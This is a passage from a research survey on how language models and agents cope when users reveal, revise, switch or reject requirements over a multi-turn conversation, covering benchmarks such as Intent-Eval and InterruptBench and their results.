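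The remaining failures probably come from other parts of the conversation. The same model also writes the replies, and a booking involves about five searches, any of which may lead to a poor reply. Even with queries built from the true requirements, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in only 22% of bookings, while OLMo 2 32B succeeded in 69%. The T5 tracker matched the controller's success rate with fewer exact queries, which is further evidence that success depends on more than exact queries. Its main disadvantage is that it introduced errors into about a third of the queries that were already right.

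The controller does little about revisions. Of its 21,591 edits in the main test, 59% deleted a detail, 40% added one and fewer than 2% replaced a value. Deleting values that the database doesn't accept would alone have raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 44.5%. When Dokme and Heck applied the controller to the missing details they had sorted earlier, it restored 83% of the unused values but only 13% of those where the model preferred a competing value. In most cases with a competing value, the user's messages contained no value the controller could use.

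This is a weakness in ordinary conversation, where a user may accept the assistant's suggestion with "book it" and never say the restaurant's name. On dialogues written by people, the controller raised the share of exactly correct queries from 17% to 33%, about half the gain it made with simulated users.

### Agents that book and plan

More recent tests give models booking tools and let the user change more than one detail. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) simulates customers of airlines, shops and banks who switch to a new goal partway through, for example from checking transactions to disputing one. In a set of airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92% of these switches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 49%.

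"Recovered" means only that the model acknowledged the new goal and didn't hand the customer over to a person. Claude recovered from fewer switches but had the highest overall task score, 70% compared with GPT-4o's 60%. As with Dokme and Heck's queries, completing the task takes more than getting the user's wishes right.

Newer models still lose track of requirements when they plan whole trips. In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in June 2026 on 153 conversations in which travellers change their budget, party or schedule, or have to replan because of bad weather or closures. They scored separately whether each new plan included the latest change and whether it kept everything else the traveller had asked for. Gemma 4 31B was best at including the latest change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at keeping the other requirements. Models often dropped earlier requirements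 as the conversation went on.

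## Tasks whose requirements change from turn to turn

A booking consists of separate details, so when the user gives a new price range, an assistant can change that entry and keep the rest. In a programming task or a maths problem, one new detail can change the whole answer. Models have trouble with such tasks even when the user only gives the details one at a time and revises none of them.

### Details that arrive one at a time

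Laban and colleagues split complete tasks into pieces that they call shards. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveals in later messages how fast he works, how many he wants and how fast they melt. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before it learns about the melting would get three hours. This isn't an old-value error, because the user hasn't taken anything back. The test contains no revisions apart from occasional corrections that the simulated user made unprompted, so it is a useful baseline for tests with revisions.

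The experiment covered 15 models, the newest from 2025, and six kinds of task. On average, scores were 39% lower in conversation than when the model received the original task in one message. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 97% to 73% on Python programming, from 92% to 71% on maths and from 93% to 46% on database queries. Rewording the tasks explains little of the drop, since models kept 95% of their original scores when they received all the shards as a list in one message. Scores fell in conversation even though a model could try again after each message and only its best attempt counted.

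Models also became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile of the scores. The gap more than doubled in conversation, to about 50 points, while the 90th percentile fell by only 16%. So models could often still solve a task in conversation, but might fail the same task on another run.

Laban and colleagues' explanation is that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. In programming and maths, the average score was 31% when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when it came in the last fifth. The comparison doesn't hold the problem constant, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of problem that prompt early answers. Answer length also supports the explanation. Correct programs were 27% longer on average when the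 model had written them over several messages, as one would expect if models patch earlier attempts instead of starting again.

When a new message only adds work, performance may not drop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. Performance also dropped less on questions that require a model to look up and combine several facts. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models such questions along with a search system. Scores fell by 12% when the system searched with all of the user's messages and by 16% when it used only the latest one.

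Newer models do somewhat better on the original tasks. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss was 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

### Building a conversation backwards

If the user also revises the task, the correct answer changes during the conversation, which makes scoring harder. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with a task with a known answer and inventing the messages that lead up to it. After the last message, the user's request always matches the original task, so the original answer still applies.

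One of their source tasks is to count the female customers in the district of Sokolov who were born before 1950. The table shows how a short conversation could lead to this task. One builds the conversation from the bottom row up.

| What the user does | Kind of change | Current request |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a list of female customers born before 1940 | Start | List the women born before 1940 |
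| Adds that they should be in Sokolov | Detail revealed | List the women in Sokolov born before 1940 |
| Corrects the year to 1950 | Detail revised | List the women in Sokolov born before 1950 |
| Asks for the number instead of the list | Task switched | Count the women in Sokolov born before 1950 |

A language model generates the old value (here 1940) and the earlier task (here the list). Automatic checks reject an old value unless it differs from the current one in a single detail, and reject an earlier task if facts that belong only to it would affect the final answer. In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, so a conversation has up to seven user messages. The user never suggests a change only to reject it.

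### Revised details and switched tasks

In July 2026, Tack and colleagues published tests of nine models on 200 grade-school maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 research questions that require searching a collection of documents, and 50 bugs in real software. Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy when it receives the complete task in one message, followed by its accuracy in conversation.

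| Model | Maths | Database queries | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

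One might conclude that even recent models have trouble with revised facts. However, Tack and colleagues also tested GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 on each kind of change separately, and revisions turned out to cause little of the loss. These are the results for GPT 5.5:

| Changes in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
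| Two details revealed | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details revised | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two task switches | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Two of each | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Two revisions lowered GPT 5.5's accuracy by two points in maths and three in database queries, while two task switches lowered it by 11.5 and 15 points. The pattern is less clear in search and coding. In search, revealing details one at a time hurt performance most, yet GPT 5.5 did better when the conversation also contained revisions and switches. More changes are unlikely to make a task easier, so chance probably plays a part. In coding, the apparent gain from revisions is only two more bugs solved out of 50 tasks.

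Revisions hurt performance only a little, which fits the results for recent models on overwritten values and revised requirements. The simulated user also makes corrections easy to recognise, with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that," and each detail has few old values. A switch to a new question is harder, because the model has to drop the old question but keep the details that still apply. In maths, accuracy was lower when more details or revisions followed a switch than when the switch came last.

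Longer conversations alone don't explain the drop in accuracy. GPT 5.1 solved 87% of the maths problems when the conversation had four user messages and one change of each kind. Adding three messages that repeated earlier ones left its accuracy at 87.5%, but adding three more changes lowered it to 82%.

GPT 5.1's score of zero in coding has a different cause. The model could make up to 100 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test, after each user message, and it often used them all or ran out of time. It used most of its calls to look through the code and fewer than 4% to run or edit it. It scored 62% with two revisions and fell to zero only in conversations with task switches. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero in the combined test. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200 calls because they reached the 100-call limit more often, so the coding scores don't compare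 all models on equal terms. Because some agents used up their calls or time, a score of zero doesn't show whether they had understood the latest request.

### Whether the model knows the current request

Tack and colleagues tested understanding directly by asking GPT 5.1, after each message in the maths conversations, to state what the user currently wanted. A separate model compared each statement with the true request.

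| Kind of change | Request correct, one change | Request correct, two changes | Final answer correct, two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail revealed | 99% | 98% | 97.0% |
| Detail revised | 98% | 96% | 96.5% |
| Task switched | 89% | 82% | 87.0% |

GPT 5.1 nearly always identified the current request correctly after a revision, but not after a switch. Its final answers follow the same pattern, which suggests that misidentifying the request causes much of the loss from switches. The table compares averages, though, so we can't tell whether the misidentified requests and the wrong answers occurred in the same conversations. Letting GPT 5.1 reason before each reply made little difference. In the combined test, it scored 82% with reasoning and 83% without in maths, and 66% with and 64% without in database queries.

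If a model loses track of the request, restating it should help. Laban and colleagues tested this in conversations without revisions by having the user repeat all earlier details, either in every message or once at the end. Across four kinds of task, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59% to 65% with repetition in every message and to 77% with the final recap, compared with 93% for the original tasks. The final recap is unrealistic because a real assistant can't know which message will be the last, and because the user also told the model that its previous answers were wrong.

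When users revise details, a recap of everything they have said would include the old values. Tack and colleagues therefore wrote recaps containing only the current task and current values. For the example above, the recap would contain the request for the number of women in Sokolov born before 1950 and leave out the list and the year 1940. After two task switches, these recaps raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%. A general instruction to list the relevant conditions before answering also helped, though less.

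For every kind of change, GPT 5.5 scored below its 80% on the original questions, even with the correct recap. The earlier conversation may have distracted the model, which is the explanation Tack and colleagues favour. But the recap also rewords the question, and rewording alone lowered scores by about 5% in Laban and colleagues' test. The five-point gap that remained after task switches is also a difference of only five questions.

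### Earlier replies as an obstacle

A recap leaves the model's own earlier replies in the context, and several experiments suggest that these replies cause part of the trouble. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues tested this in *The Cost of Conversation* (November 2026) with questions about videos. A model sees 24 frames and has to identify, for example, the object the user has in mind. The clues are all true, and they arrive either together or one per message. Across 18 models, accuracy relative to giving the clues in a single paragraph was 97% when they came as a list in one message and 75% when they came one at a time. OpenAI's o3 lost the least accuracy, and InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, lost the most.

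For six models, Suresh and colleagues then edited the recorded conversations and had each model give its final answer again. They removed the earlier replies, replaced each with "Noted.", repeated the full question at the end, or inserted a wrong answer.

| Model | Unedited | Replies removed | "Noted." | Question repeated | Wrong answer inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6% | 50.8% | 47.1% | 46.2% | 15.7% |
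| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1% | 45.1% | 42.5% | 46.8% | 17.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4% | 52.5% | 49.2% | 48.9% | 23.2% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 25.8% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8% | 27.1% | 7.9% | 26.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2% | 53.8% | 55.1% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

All six models did better without their earlier replies in the context. A wrong answer in the history greatly lowered the accuracy of the five open models but hardly affected GPT-4.1. When the experimenters greyed out the video frames that showed the answer, models lost less accuracy with their earlier replies in the context than without them. This suggests that models partly relied on those replies instead of the video.

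Text conversations show a similar effect. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, repeated Laban and colleagues' maths test without the model's earlier replies and found that accuracy partly recovered. In one of the real chatbot conversations they also studied, a user who has received code for UMAP, a method for visualising data, asks for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model copies a setting from the UMAP code that causes a bug in the new program, but it writes correct code when its earlier reply is left out of the context.

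Huang and colleagues had a model check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies, and it found them in 14%. The most common kind was continuing with an earlier approach after the user had given a new instruction. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is good evidence that length alone wasn't the cause, but some of the problems might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history.

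These results matter for revisions because a reply based on an old value often repeats it. If an assistant drafts an invitation for Tuesday and the user then changes the day, "Tuesday" already appears in both the user's earlier message and the draft. Guo and colleagues found that repeating an old value could make small models more likely to return it, and repetition in an assistant's own replies may have the same effect.

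Deleting every reply would make some requests impossible to understand, such as "the second one is not working". Huang and colleagues got better results by replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary. In real conversations, a model judge often rated the resulting answers as high as or higher than those based on the full history.

### Rewriting the request

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have said, then take the result to a new conversation. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) automate this with a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and writes one complete request. The assistant answers this request without seeing the conversation. Another model writes a short list of rules for the mediator after comparing failed conversations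 with complete versions of the same tasks, using five examples of each kind of task.

On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, the mediator raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with more than 90% for the original requests. GPT-4o mini improved from 54% to 74% with the mediator, but only to 55% with a summary of the conversation and 57% with Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user in external memory.

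Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem is how users express themselves. They argue that short messages leave out information, so the model assumes what a typical user would want, and that neither a larger model nor better training alone can correct this. This may be true of many real conversations, but it is a weak explanation of the benchmark results. By the last message, the user has given every detail, and models do well when they receive the same details as a list. The mediator's rules also don't supply any missing facts about the task. One rule is to collect details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. The improvement with the mediator is therefore equally consistent with a model's own replies hurting its performance.

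The benchmark has almost no revisions, so whether the mediator would help with them is uncertain. The same rule requires it to collect all the numbers the user has given. If the user first asked for customers born before 1940 and then corrected the year to 1950, a mediator that followed the rule literally would include both years. It would need another rule to keep only the current value.

### Finding the misread message

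Rewriting the whole request discards everything the assistant has worked out. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) instead try to find the message that the assistant misunderstood. Their method, Loci, starts when the user rejects a proposal. It assumes that the assistant has recorded how it interpreted each message and that there is a finite list of things the user might want.

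Suppose a user wants a direct flight that costs less than $200 and leaves no earlier than 6 p.m. The assistant records the first two requirements correctly but records the departure time as "before 6 p.m." It proposes the only flight that meets all three recorded requirements, and the user rejects it. Of the three other possible flights, two fail only the recorded departure time, and one fails only the requirement to be direct. If the assistant considers each of the three equally likely to be the one the user wants, it should assign a probability of two thirds to the departure time being wrong and one third to the requirement to be direct being wrong.

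In general, the probability that requirement $i$ is wrong is

$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,\bigl[1-\ell_i(x)\bigr]$$

Here $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants option $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if $x$ meets recorded requirement $i$ and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the probabilities of the options that the requirement rules out. An option that fails several requirements usually gets a lower probability, since the assistant would have had to make several mistakes for the user to want it.

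Loci then deletes the most suspicious requirement if its $c_i$ is high and keeps it if $c_i$ is low. If $c_i$ is in between, Loci asks the user, for example, whether they really want to leave before 6 p.m. This avoids unnecessary questions when the evidence is clear and avoids deleting correct information when it isn't.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions and naturally misunderstood some of the answers. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8 further steps (questions, checks or wrong guesses) to reach the right answer. The best of the simpler methods, which checked the most recent interpretations first, needed 20, and starting again needed 42. Llama was worse than Loci at finding its own mistakes. Using Loci's ranking of the interpretations instead of Llama's reduced the number of steps needed to recover by 41%, even when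 both methods asked the user about every suspicious interpretation.

The advantage was smaller in travel dialogues from MultiWOZ, where the experimenters inserted the mistakes. Loci needed 2.6 further interactions on average, compared with 3.2 for starting again. Deleting every suspicious requirement without checking worked better than Loci's usual policy, probably because the assistant could recover a deleted detail with one simple question.

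Loci assumes that what the user wants stays the same throughout the conversation, so Morosini and colleagues exclude revisions. If a user rejects a direct flight after deciding that a stopover is fine, the requirement the assistant recorded was correct at the time. The outdated requirement might still get a high score, because it rules out flights that the user would now accept. But the method can't tell a change of mind from a misunderstanding, and it doesn't prioritize later messages over earlier ones.

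## Changes the user proposes and then accepts or rejects

In the tests by Tack and colleagues, every change the user mentioned took effect. But users also ask whether a change would make sense and then accept or reject it.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen and colleagues, September 2026) introduces *Intent-Eval*, a benchmark that tests models on both accepted and rejected changes, using 414 tasks from Laban and colleagues. The tasks are 103 maths problems, 100 programming tasks, 107 database queries and 104 "actions", in which the model writes calls to software functions.

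### Four versions of each conversation

Each task arrives in pieces, one per message. In three of the four versions, the experimenters insert two extra user messages after the piece that contains a chosen requirement. In the four-bag example, each bag contains 50 pounds of onions at $1.50 a pound.

| Version | Inserted messages | Current number of bags | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 4 | $300 |
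| Clarification | Two questions about the role of the number of bags | 4 | $300 |
| Rejected change | A proposal of 2 bags, then "Ignore that revision." | 4 | $300 |
| Accepted change | The same proposal, then "Let it change as proposed." | 2 | $150 |

Neither the acceptance nor the rejection repeats a number, so after a rejection the model has to find the four bags in the original message. The user then supplies the remaining details, and only the last answer counts. Another language model writes the user's messages, except for the inserted ones.

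Each task also has four single-turn controls. One states only the original task, and another states only the revised task. The other two state the original task and a proposed change, which is rejected in one and accepted in the other.

### How much each version costs

Averaged over eight models, accuracy was 91.73% when the original task came in one message and 55.43% when it came in pieces over several turns, a drop of 36.30 percentage points. Compared with the uninterrupted multi-turn conversation, accuracy was 4.43 points lower with a clarification, 5.55 points lower when the user proposed a change and then accepted it, and 8.06 points lower when the user rejected the change.

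An accepted change therefore cost only 1.12 points more than harmless clarification, a difference of 37 answers out of 3,312. The revised tasks were also slightly harder, since models scored 0.88 points lower on them when the message stated them directly. The overall averages are thus weak evidence that accepting a change causes confusion of its own. However, they combine quite different results:

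| Task | One message | No change | Clarification | Accepted change | Rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 93.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| Programming | 86.9% | 74.8% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| Database queries | 91.5% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 31.8% |
| Actions | 94.8% | 45.6% | 41.5% | 41.8% | 40.9% |

About two thirds of the loss from clarification comes from programming, where clarification lowered scores more than accepting or rejecting a change did. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, solved 88% of the programming tasks both in the uninterrupted conversation and after an accepted change, but only 58% after clarification. It isn't clear why two questions about a function's name had such a large effect. Without the programming tasks, scores fell 2.0 points after clarification, 4.1 after an accepted change and 7.5 after a rejected one, so accepting or rejecting a change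 does seem to cause some extra errors.

The effect of a rejected change also varied widely by model. Scores fell by 2 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5, 9 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 19 for Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model.

### The same decisions in a single message

Part of the confusion occurs even without a multi-turn conversation. When a single message contained the whole task, including a proposal and the decision on it, accuracy was 5.74 points lower after an acceptance and 7.52 points lower after a rejection than when the message stated the same task directly. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, account for nearly two thirds of the loss from rejections. The other six models lost an average of 3.5 points on rejections.

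Ambiguous wording may explain some of the loss from accepted changes. In the onion example, the user first writes that the chef bought four bags, then adds as a "last minute thought" that the chef bought two, and then writes "Okay, let's do that." A reader could take this as a second purchase, for a total of six bags and $450. Rejections are clearer because the user tells the model to ignore the revision, so ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for those errors.

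### Whether models treat everything mentioned as current

Chen and colleagues suggest that models confuse what the user has mentioned with what is in effect. They took tasks that a model had solved in the uninterrupted conversation but failed after the user accepted or rejected a proposal. They then checked whether the wrong answers contained inactive content, meaning a rejected proposal or a requirement that an accepted proposal had replaced. Across ten models, inactive content appeared in 446 of 748 of these errors after rejections (59.63%) and 201 of 649 after acceptances (30.97%).

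Some of these answers clearly used the wrong value. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested raising Jairus's pay to $0.90, then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and calculated a difference of $8 instead of $6. In another problem, the user accepted an increase in a car payment from 20% to 21% of a paycheck, but Claude Sonnet 5 kept using 20%. Only the second answer is an old-value error, because the first used a newer value that never took effect.

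Many of the errors without inactive content, which make up 40% of new errors after rejections and 69% after acceptances, may come from ordinary variation between runs. Laban and colleagues had already found large differences between runs of the same task. The accuracy figures imply that about 345 tasks went from wrong to right after a rejection and about 442 after an acceptance, although a rejected proposal is unlikely to make a task easier. If chance produces as many new errors as new successes, it would account for about 46% of the new errors after rejections and 68% after acceptances. These shares are close to the 40% and 69% without inactive content, but the match could be a coincidence. Running the uninterrupted conversations a second time would show how many results change by chance.

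Inactive content in an answer doesn't prove that the model used it. Intent-Eval's check covered the whole final response, including explanations and code comments, so a wrong answer that correctly noted the rejection would also count as containing inactive content. In *Nothing to See Here*, Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) had six models draft documents and messages, then remove an item when the user asked. About half of the replies mentioned the edit, but only 3.1% kept the item as part of the content. The tasks are too different to apply this figure to Intent-Eval, but it shows that a model can mention a withdrawn item without using it. In maths, a small number such as 2 can also appear in a calculation for unrelated reasons. It would help to know how often correct answers contain inactive content.

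Models wrongly used rejected values more than twice as often as replaced ones. A rejected value is the last one the user gave for the requirement, so a tendency to use the latest value would explain this difference better than a tendency to treat every value mentioned as current, which might cause similar numbers of both errors.

The assistant's own replies could add to the problem. When the user asks for an opinion on a proposal, the assistant may discuss the new value or even calculate with it before the user rejects it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how the assistant's earlier replies affect its answers in tasks without proposals. Replacing all of those replies with "Acknowledged" and having five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, answer again raised scores by only 2.7 points on average. But in 64% of 237 conversations chosen because the model had done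 worse than when given the full task, replacing one particular reply improved the result. Some of these improvements could be due to chance, because each conversation had several replies to try. On a smaller set of conversations with Qwen3-14B, editing a reply helped more than running the conversation again unchanged. A similar experiment that replaced only the reply to a rejected proposal would show how much that reply contributes to the errors in Intent-Eval.

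### Low scores on database queries and actions

In the uninterrupted conversations, five of the eight models, ranging from Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, solved between 42% and 43% of the database tasks. All five solved more than 92% when the task came in one message. Models of such different strength would not normally score so similarly, so something in the set-up may be limiting them. On the action tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41% and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 38%.

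Laban and colleagues' original experiment also found low scores on these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44% on database queries and 36% on actions in conversation, but more than 97% on both when given the full instruction. In Tack and colleagues' test, GPT 5.5 lost only four points on database queries when the user revealed two details one at a time. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how researchers build the conversation.

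One likely cause is the answer format. The actions tasks require function calls without any explanation, whereas a conversation encourages the model to explain itself. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait for missing details in maths conversations, then briefly trained them on final answers, using 45 to 67 examples for actions and 96 to 201 for database queries. Accuracy rose from 28–45% to 66–89% on actions and from 25–40% to 51–82% on database queries. The extra examples mainly taught the answer format, although the earlier maths training probably helped too. On actions, OLMo 2 13B and Phi-4 did better in conversation than they had with a single message before the training. The strict checker had been rejecting some of their answers that had the right meaning.

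The results for decisions are hard to interpret. Most database and actions tasks fail before the user proposes anything, so they can't show whether a later decision would have caused an error. When accuracy falls after a decision, the model may have used the wrong value or added an explanation that the checker doesn't allow.

Maths gives better evidence because models solved 64% of the problems in the uninterrupted conversation and every revision changes a number that affects the answer. A rejected change lowered accuracy by 11 points, compared with 2 for clarification. Inactive content was also more common than average, appearing in 67.70% of new errors after rejections and 47.94% after acceptances.

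### What a renamed function can show

In all 100 programming tasks, the user proposes only a new name for a function or method. For example, the user first asks for a function called `intersperse`, which inserts a number between the elements of a list, and then proposes the name `intersperse_revised`. An otherwise correct program fails if it uses the wrong name. It also fails if it defines both names, although a developer might sensibly keep the old name so that existing code still works.

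The test therefore shows whether a model chooses the right label, but not whether it can revise the work that depends on a changed fact. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored at least 85% in all four versions of the programming conversations. Chen and colleagues suggest that progress in coding has made such models more robust in conversation. The scores may also be high because a new name is an easy change to make.

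Some models seem to prefer the original name. One scored 99% in the uninterrupted conversation and 94% after a rejection, but only 44% after an acceptance. This result accounts for 30% of the net loss from accepted changes across all eight models and four kinds of task. In the single-message tests, Qwen3-8B scored lower after an acceptance (42%) than after a rejection (71%), while Llama 3.1 8B scored higher after an acceptance (43%) than after a rejection (24%). A general tendency to treat whatever the user mentioned as current does not easily explain both patterns.

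In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle changes to what a program should do. They gave five tasks from public software projects to seven models, each run in two agent programs. In one task, a program that looks up secrets such as passwords should report an error if a required secret is missing, but return a default value if the missing secret is optional. The user either states the final requirements directly or reaches them indirectly, such as by replacing a requirement or cancelling a temporary one. The agent reads the whole history before it starts work.

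Average success was 78.8% with the direct request, 81.1% after a replacement and 80.3% after a cancellation, so neither kind of change lowered average success. But of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct request and had results for every route, 35 included a failure on at least one of the four other routes. Agents failed 19 times when the requirements were simply repeated, 13 times after a cancellation, 11 times when the requirements were split across messages and 8 times after a replacement, with more than one failure in some cases.

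Chance could explain much of the figure of 35. An agent that failed one run in ten at random would fail at least one of four runs 34% of the time ($1-0.9^4$). Repetition also caused more failures than replacement or cancellation, so the problem isn't specific to changed requirements.

### Several rejected proposals in a row

Chen and colleagues tested whether the harm accumulates by inserting up to four pairs of messages about the same requirement. Each pair was either a clarification or a new proposal followed by a rejection. In a separate test of persistence, they added only clarifications after a single decision. The table gives average accuracy for four open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 26B.

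| Messages added | None | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifications | 47.6% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| Rejected proposals | 47.6% | 32.2% | 27.1% | 25.9% | 26.8% |
| Clarifications after one rejection | 31.4% | 30.1% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| Clarifications after one acceptance | 40.9% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 37.4% |

Four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 20.8 points and four clarifications by 8.1, so longer conversations alone don't explain the harm from rejections. Nearly three quarters of the loss came from the first rejection, and accuracy hardly changed after the second. If each rejected value competed equally with the current one, as in Guo and colleagues' simple model of attention, the drop after the first rejection would imply an accuracy of about 16% after four, but actual accuracy was 27%. The models may start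 to recognise the pattern of proposal and rejection, or the tasks they still solve may be ones where the proposals matter little.

Four clarifications after the user's decision lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points if the user had rejected the change and 3.5 points if they had accepted it. Six other models, including the newer commercial ones, showed the same general trends, and their accuracy fell especially far in maths after repeated rejections.

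A brief rejection such as "Ignore that revision" may leave the rejected value too prominent. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that telling a model not to mention something can make the model more likely to mention it. According to *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a concept that a model has been told to suppress can still be read from its activations, though less clearly than one that the prompt simply mentions.

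Naming the rejected options again can still help if the message makes their status clear. Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, had three open models improve a phone-operating agent by repeatedly choosing from 40 possible edits. The models could see which edits had failed but often proposed them again. A sentence saying which edits were already in use or rejected lowered the rate of repeated proposals by 16 percentage points, compared with a neutral list of the same edits. The models had chosen the failed edits themselves and still favoured them when the experimenters removed the history, so their own preferences probably caused some of the repetition. In Intent-Eval, by contrast, the user makes the proposals and a fixed rule selects the new values.

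## Agents interrupted in the middle of a task

In most of the tests so far, a model could recover from a revision by giving the correct answer. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, may already have acted on the old value when the user revises it. For example, an assistant might book a room for Tuesday and email the team before the user writes "make that Thursday". The assistant then has to plan for Thursday, but it also has to correct the booking and tell the team about the change.

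What it can do depends on the action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish four classes:

| Class | Example | After the user chooses Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (changes nothing) | Checking which rooms are free on Tuesday | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Saving a draft invitation for Tuesday | Delete the draft |
| Compensable | Emailing the invitation | Send a correction |
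| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file that Tuesday's meeting didn't need | Tell the user that the file is gone |

A developer can remove the old value from an agent's context at any time, but improving the model cannot undo the sending of an email that the agent wrote using that value.

### Interrupted web tasks

In April 2026, Zou and colleagues published InterruptBench, a benchmark that interrupts agents while they use websites. It has 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's management system. The agent works on each task by clicking and typing, with up to 30 calls to the model.

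For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three faulty opening requests, each with a later message that restores the original request. The opening request lacks a necessary detail in an addition, contains a wrong detail in a revision, and contains an extra condition in a retraction. The experimenters first let the agent carry out the opening request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the later message 60% of the way through, so an agent that had taken ten actions would receive it after the sixth.

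The main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes within $k$ actions of the interruption:

$$SR(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\tau_i\le k]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent needs after the interruption to complete task $i$. A baseline agent never receives the update, but the checker still compares its result with the final request.

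The curves rise steeply for about ten actions and then flatten, so agents that adapt mostly do so quickly. After a revision, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate passed 50% within about 15 actions, while the baseline stayed near zero. The table gives the final success rates, calculated from the paper's task counts. Each cell lists the baseline first, then the agent that received the update.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
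|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Each model scored about the same on all three types of update once it had received the update. Without the update, scores varied much more between types. Every update was supposed to change the correct result, yet Opus got 30% of the retraction tasks right without being told that the user had dropped a condition. Either many of these conditions made no difference or the agent had ignored them, so the retraction results are weaker evidence that agents can take in an update.

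InterruptBench has no single-turn control. Opus failed 46% of the revision tasks, but some of these may have been too hard for it even without an interruption. The results therefore show that agents use updates, but don't measure how much an interruption lowers their success rate.

### Timing, tokens and repeated interruptions

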